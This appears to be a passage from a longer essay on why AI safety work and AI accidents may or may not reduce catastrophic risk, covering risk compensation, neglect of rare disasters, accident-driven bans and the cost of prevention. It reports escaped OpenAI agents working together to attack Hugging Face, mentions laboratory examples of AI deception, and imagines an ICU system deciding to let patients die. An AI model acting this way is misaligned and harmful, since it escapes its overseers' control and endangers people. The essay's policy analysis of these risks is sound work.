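Added safety work should typically increase the danger when both parts of Trammell's core condition hold. The developer must prefer life without AI to a catastrophe, and fear of catastrophe must be keeping capability far below the level the developer would otherwise choose. Once capability reaches its limit, further safety work helps.

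Overconfidence makes the problem worse. A developer that thinks safety work is twice as effective as it really is chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With four units of safety work and no limit, capability rises from 3 to 7, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe drops from 47 to 17 per cent.

Trammell expects risk compensation to usually be only partial, and takes no position on how much it matters for AI. Early improvements in aircraft safety made flying common, which made crashes more common too. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Trammell also notes that many studies, including some of drivers, found little or no compensation, though people may take years to adjust.

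In Trammell's view, fear was not holding developers back much in 2024, so added safety was unlikely to backfire yet. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that this has begun to change, although they lasted only weeks. The company resumed work once it had stricter safeguards, much as the developer in the model would. This doesn't show that the safeguards increased the danger, since competitive pressure might have led OpenAI to resume without them.

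Trammell suggests policies that both require more safety work and cap capability. Another option is to focus on improving the safety of systems that developers were going to release anyway.

Some philosophers have described another way safety work can backfire. If an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and will do more damage the more powerful it is when it fails, then a safeguard that only delays the first failure makes that failure worse. The argument does not apply to a safeguard that makes failure less likely or limits the damage.

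### Predictable and unpredictable deaths

Even a developer that wants to prevent a catastrophe may do too little if it will probably never see one. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue that people usually take less care to prevent a small chance of many deaths than to prevent a steady number of deaths, even when the average number of deaths is the same.

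Suppose each of 1,000 laboratories has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. On average, each laboratory causes one death a year, the same as a factory where one worker dies every year. The factory's manager can hardly ignore the deaths, but a laboratory's director has a 97 per cent chance of working for 30 years without an accident. A government responsible for all the laboratories, though, should expect about one accident a year.

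One reason for the neglect, according to Lipsitch and colleagues, is that common ways of estimating low probabilities tend to underestimate them. A director who relied only on the laboratory's own record would probably put the chance of an accident at zero. Another reason is that organizations can have rational incentives to act as if the danger were smaller than it is. For example, a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other $99 billion.

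Lipsitch and colleagues see no ethical reason to value these lives differently. They suggest correcting the problem through policies such as regulation or compulsory liability insurance. But *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* points out that a pandemic that began in a laboratory could kill hundreds of millions of people, and even the largest insurers could not pay for that. It proposes capping liability at a high figure, which would still make laboratories more careful, and leaving the public with the rest of the risk.

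Insurance might work for AI break-ins if enough happen each year for insurers to estimate the cost. It would work badly for a catastrophe that ended civilization, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Insurers also couldn't learn to predict such a catastrophe from repeated cases.

Successful prevention can lead to neglect. *Pandemic risk* suggests that some governments may have cut malaria control too early because the disease became less visible as cases fell. It recommends planning for expected losses across all possible outcomes, including rare ones.

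Garfinkel distinguishes harm to users from harm to others, Trammell explains why developers may respond to safety by taking more risk, and Lipsitch and colleagues explain why rare disasters get too little attention. None of them makes the whole argument from disease to AI, but together their arguments suggest that a moderate AI failure could leave most of the danger in place, because the people best able to reduce it would bear only a small part of the harm and might never see the worst of it. This inference would be wrong if moderate failures led governments to change developers' incentives.

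### Whether an AI disaster would change minds

The analysis that listed eight conditions for an event to lead to policy also applied them to several possible disasters. A pandemic created with AI's help would be sudden and terrifying, but investigators might never establish AI's role. The culprit could divide the work among several accounts and models, and the companies running them might not have kept records. Governments might also respond by using more AI, for example to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

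A cyberattack on a power or water supply would be easier to attribute to AI, but it would also create demand for AI as a defence. Military robots have arrived so gradually that no single event stands out. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, which would once have seemed like science fiction.

The analysis left escaped AI agents for later research. Judged by the same conditions, the Hugging Face breach was easy to attribute, because OpenAI admitted responsibility, and it was fairly sudden. But it was much less vivid than a blackout, and the backlash was mixed, since Hugging Face itself recommended, among other things, having another AI model ready for defence.

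Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the most likely result of an AI disaster is confusion. She imagines an AI system that controls equipment in intensive care units and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time, with one hospital blaming a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. Elmore therefore wants campaigners to explain the danger before a disaster happens. Three Mile Island offers some support for this approach, because a film about a similar accident had come out just before it.

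The website If Anyone Builds It argues that AI developers probably could not learn enough from a disaster even if they tried. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside the model. The site also argues that a superintelligent AI would not reveal the danger by failing clumsily. A visible disaster would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and companies could blame its weakness and promise a more intelligent replacement.

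This is a serious problem, but knowing the cause of a failure doesn't guarantee a fix, and some protection is possible without knowing it. NASA understood the shuttle far better than anyone understands an AI model and still flew it with known faults. OpenAI can contain its agents better without understanding why they attacked Hugging Face, though that protects people only while the containment works.

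Early alarms may make people harder to alarm later. The site calls this *The Lemoine Effect*, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises a concern too early, and others rightly dismiss it, then keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. This may explain why people got used to misbehaving chatbots. But the breach of July 2026 caused far more alarm than earlier laboratory examples of AI deception, so years of false or premature alarms had not made politicians indifferent to a real attack.

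People might also accept serious harm because AI is so useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who later told the Senate that the recent incidents were warning shots, suggested in his essay "Catastrophe through Chaos" that even severe loss of life might seem small compared with AI's benefits at the time, and so give nobody a reason to pause. Under the precaution rule, the more valuable AI became, the greater the burden of giving it up would be. If that burden doubled, a harm would have to be twice as severe before people thought the precaution worthwhile.

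A reader replied to Hobbhahn that if an AI system killed dozens of people in one incident, it would probably cause enough fear to provoke an adequate response. The reader admitted that this was hard to predict, because countries judge the same danger differently. For example, French voters have generally thought nuclear power worth the risk of accidents, while Italian and German voters have not.

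A more hopeful argument is that leaders may act without a disaster. In the past, politicians could usually wait for one because their own lives were not in danger, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. If they realize this, they should treat AI as seriously as a possible war. Proponents cite nuclear weapons as a precedent.

Nuclear history only partly supports the idea that leaders will act on a danger that threatens their own lives. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete disarmament, but they could not agree on the details and built tens of thousands of weapons. Several heads of AI companies reportedly believe that their technology has a substantial chance of killing everyone, including them, yet they continue to develop it. Leaders who fear for their own lives may still think that stopping alone would only help a rival.

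### Accidents that lead to a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine a future in which humanity survives AI because the world bans research on more powerful systems. Accidents could help bring about such a ban by convincing people of the danger and by giving countries an obvious thing to ban, such as the capability that caused the accident.

Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose a small accident has a 90 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1 per cent chance of leading to a ban. For a medium accident, the two chances are 30 and 10 per cent, and for a large one they are 3 and 50 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives a 0.9 per cent chance of a ban from a small accident, 3 per cent from a medium one and 1.5 per cent from a large one. With these invented figures, a medium accident is the most likely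 route to a ban, but if medium accidents led to a ban only 2 per cent of the time, a large accident would be the most likely route.

Cappelen and colleagues add that AI must clearly have caused the accident, and that a small change to the system must not look like an adequate fix. The second requirement may be harder to meet. Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations, and OpenAI cut its training off from the live internet. Both changes were sensible and made it easier to argue that a ban was unnecessary.

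Great harm doesn't always lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues note that cars kill more than a million people a year, and air pollution about seven million, but countries have not banned cars or most other sources of pollution. A ban on dangerous AI might also have to last thousands of years, far longer than any ban that has followed an accident.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that the accident would have to be bad enough to produce a ban but not bad enough to destroy humanity. Some dangers may never produce such an accident. Banks gradually reduced their reserves before the 2008 financial crisis, but as long as they could borrow from one another, individual shortages did not lead to stricter rules. If society comes to depend on AI in a similarly fragile way, there may be no moderate failure before a very large one. Vredenburgh suggests looking for ways to measure this fragility,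 just as central banks now test how commercial banks would cope with a shock.

Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims as a means to protect other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they support making use of accidents that happen anyway, not causing them.

The warning might not have to be an accident. The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred think sudden unemployment from automation could plausibly trigger a ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because protests have usually only delayed automation. English textile workers, for example, failed to stop the machines they opposed in the nineteenth century. Concerns about automation did help inspire a lasting ban in New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. But unemployment in one country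 does little to change another country's AI policy.

### The case for fixing one harm at a time

All these arguments assume that the worst dangers of AI require more than ordinary regulation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions change slowly. That would leave time to notice problems and correct them. They prefer many separate defences close to where harm would occur to restrictions on developing powerful AI. For example, improving email filters may be a better way to stop fraudulent emails than trying to build a language model that can't write a persuasive message.

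Aviation shows how well this approach can work. Investigators study every crash in detail, and according to If Anyone Builds It, American regulators keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. California's rules on companion chatbots and the American law on intimate images similarly dealt with particular harms without restricting AI in general. On this view, a limited response to a limited harm may be adequate, and people who call it complacent are assuming a catastrophe that may never come.

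The two sides disagree mainly about whether failures will remain small and correctable. One aircraft can crash without bringing down the rest, and engineers can fix the design before the next flight. After the agents attacked Hugging Face, people could likewise still investigate and make repairs. But the agents had worked together, and OpenAI had already repaired an earlier fault without noticing the larger problem. Fixing one harm at a time works only if people have enough time after each failure to find its actual cause.

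### How much prevention might be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses COVID-19 to estimate how much a country should be willing to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. He calculates that the United States effectively spent about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP), in lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high, so Jones argues that similar spending on AI safety could be worthwhile.

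A second calculation uses the value American regulators place on preventing one death, roughly $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones's fuller model can justify at least 1 per cent a year even if people place no value on future generations.

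These results depend on how large the risk is, when it might arrive and how much of it the money would remove. Nobody knows how much the money would remove. Spending 1 per cent of GDP per head, which is about $86,000, every year for 20 years comes to $17,200 a person, ignoring economic growth and interest. That is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.17 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million should pay no more than $10 to remove it.

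The comparison with COVID-19 also counts lost economic activity as if it were spending on safety. No government chose to spend 4 per cent of GDP that way. Much of the loss came from people staying at home because they feared a disease that was killing people around them. The loss shows that a rich country can bear such a cost, but not that voters would agree to pay it for protection from a danger they have never seen.
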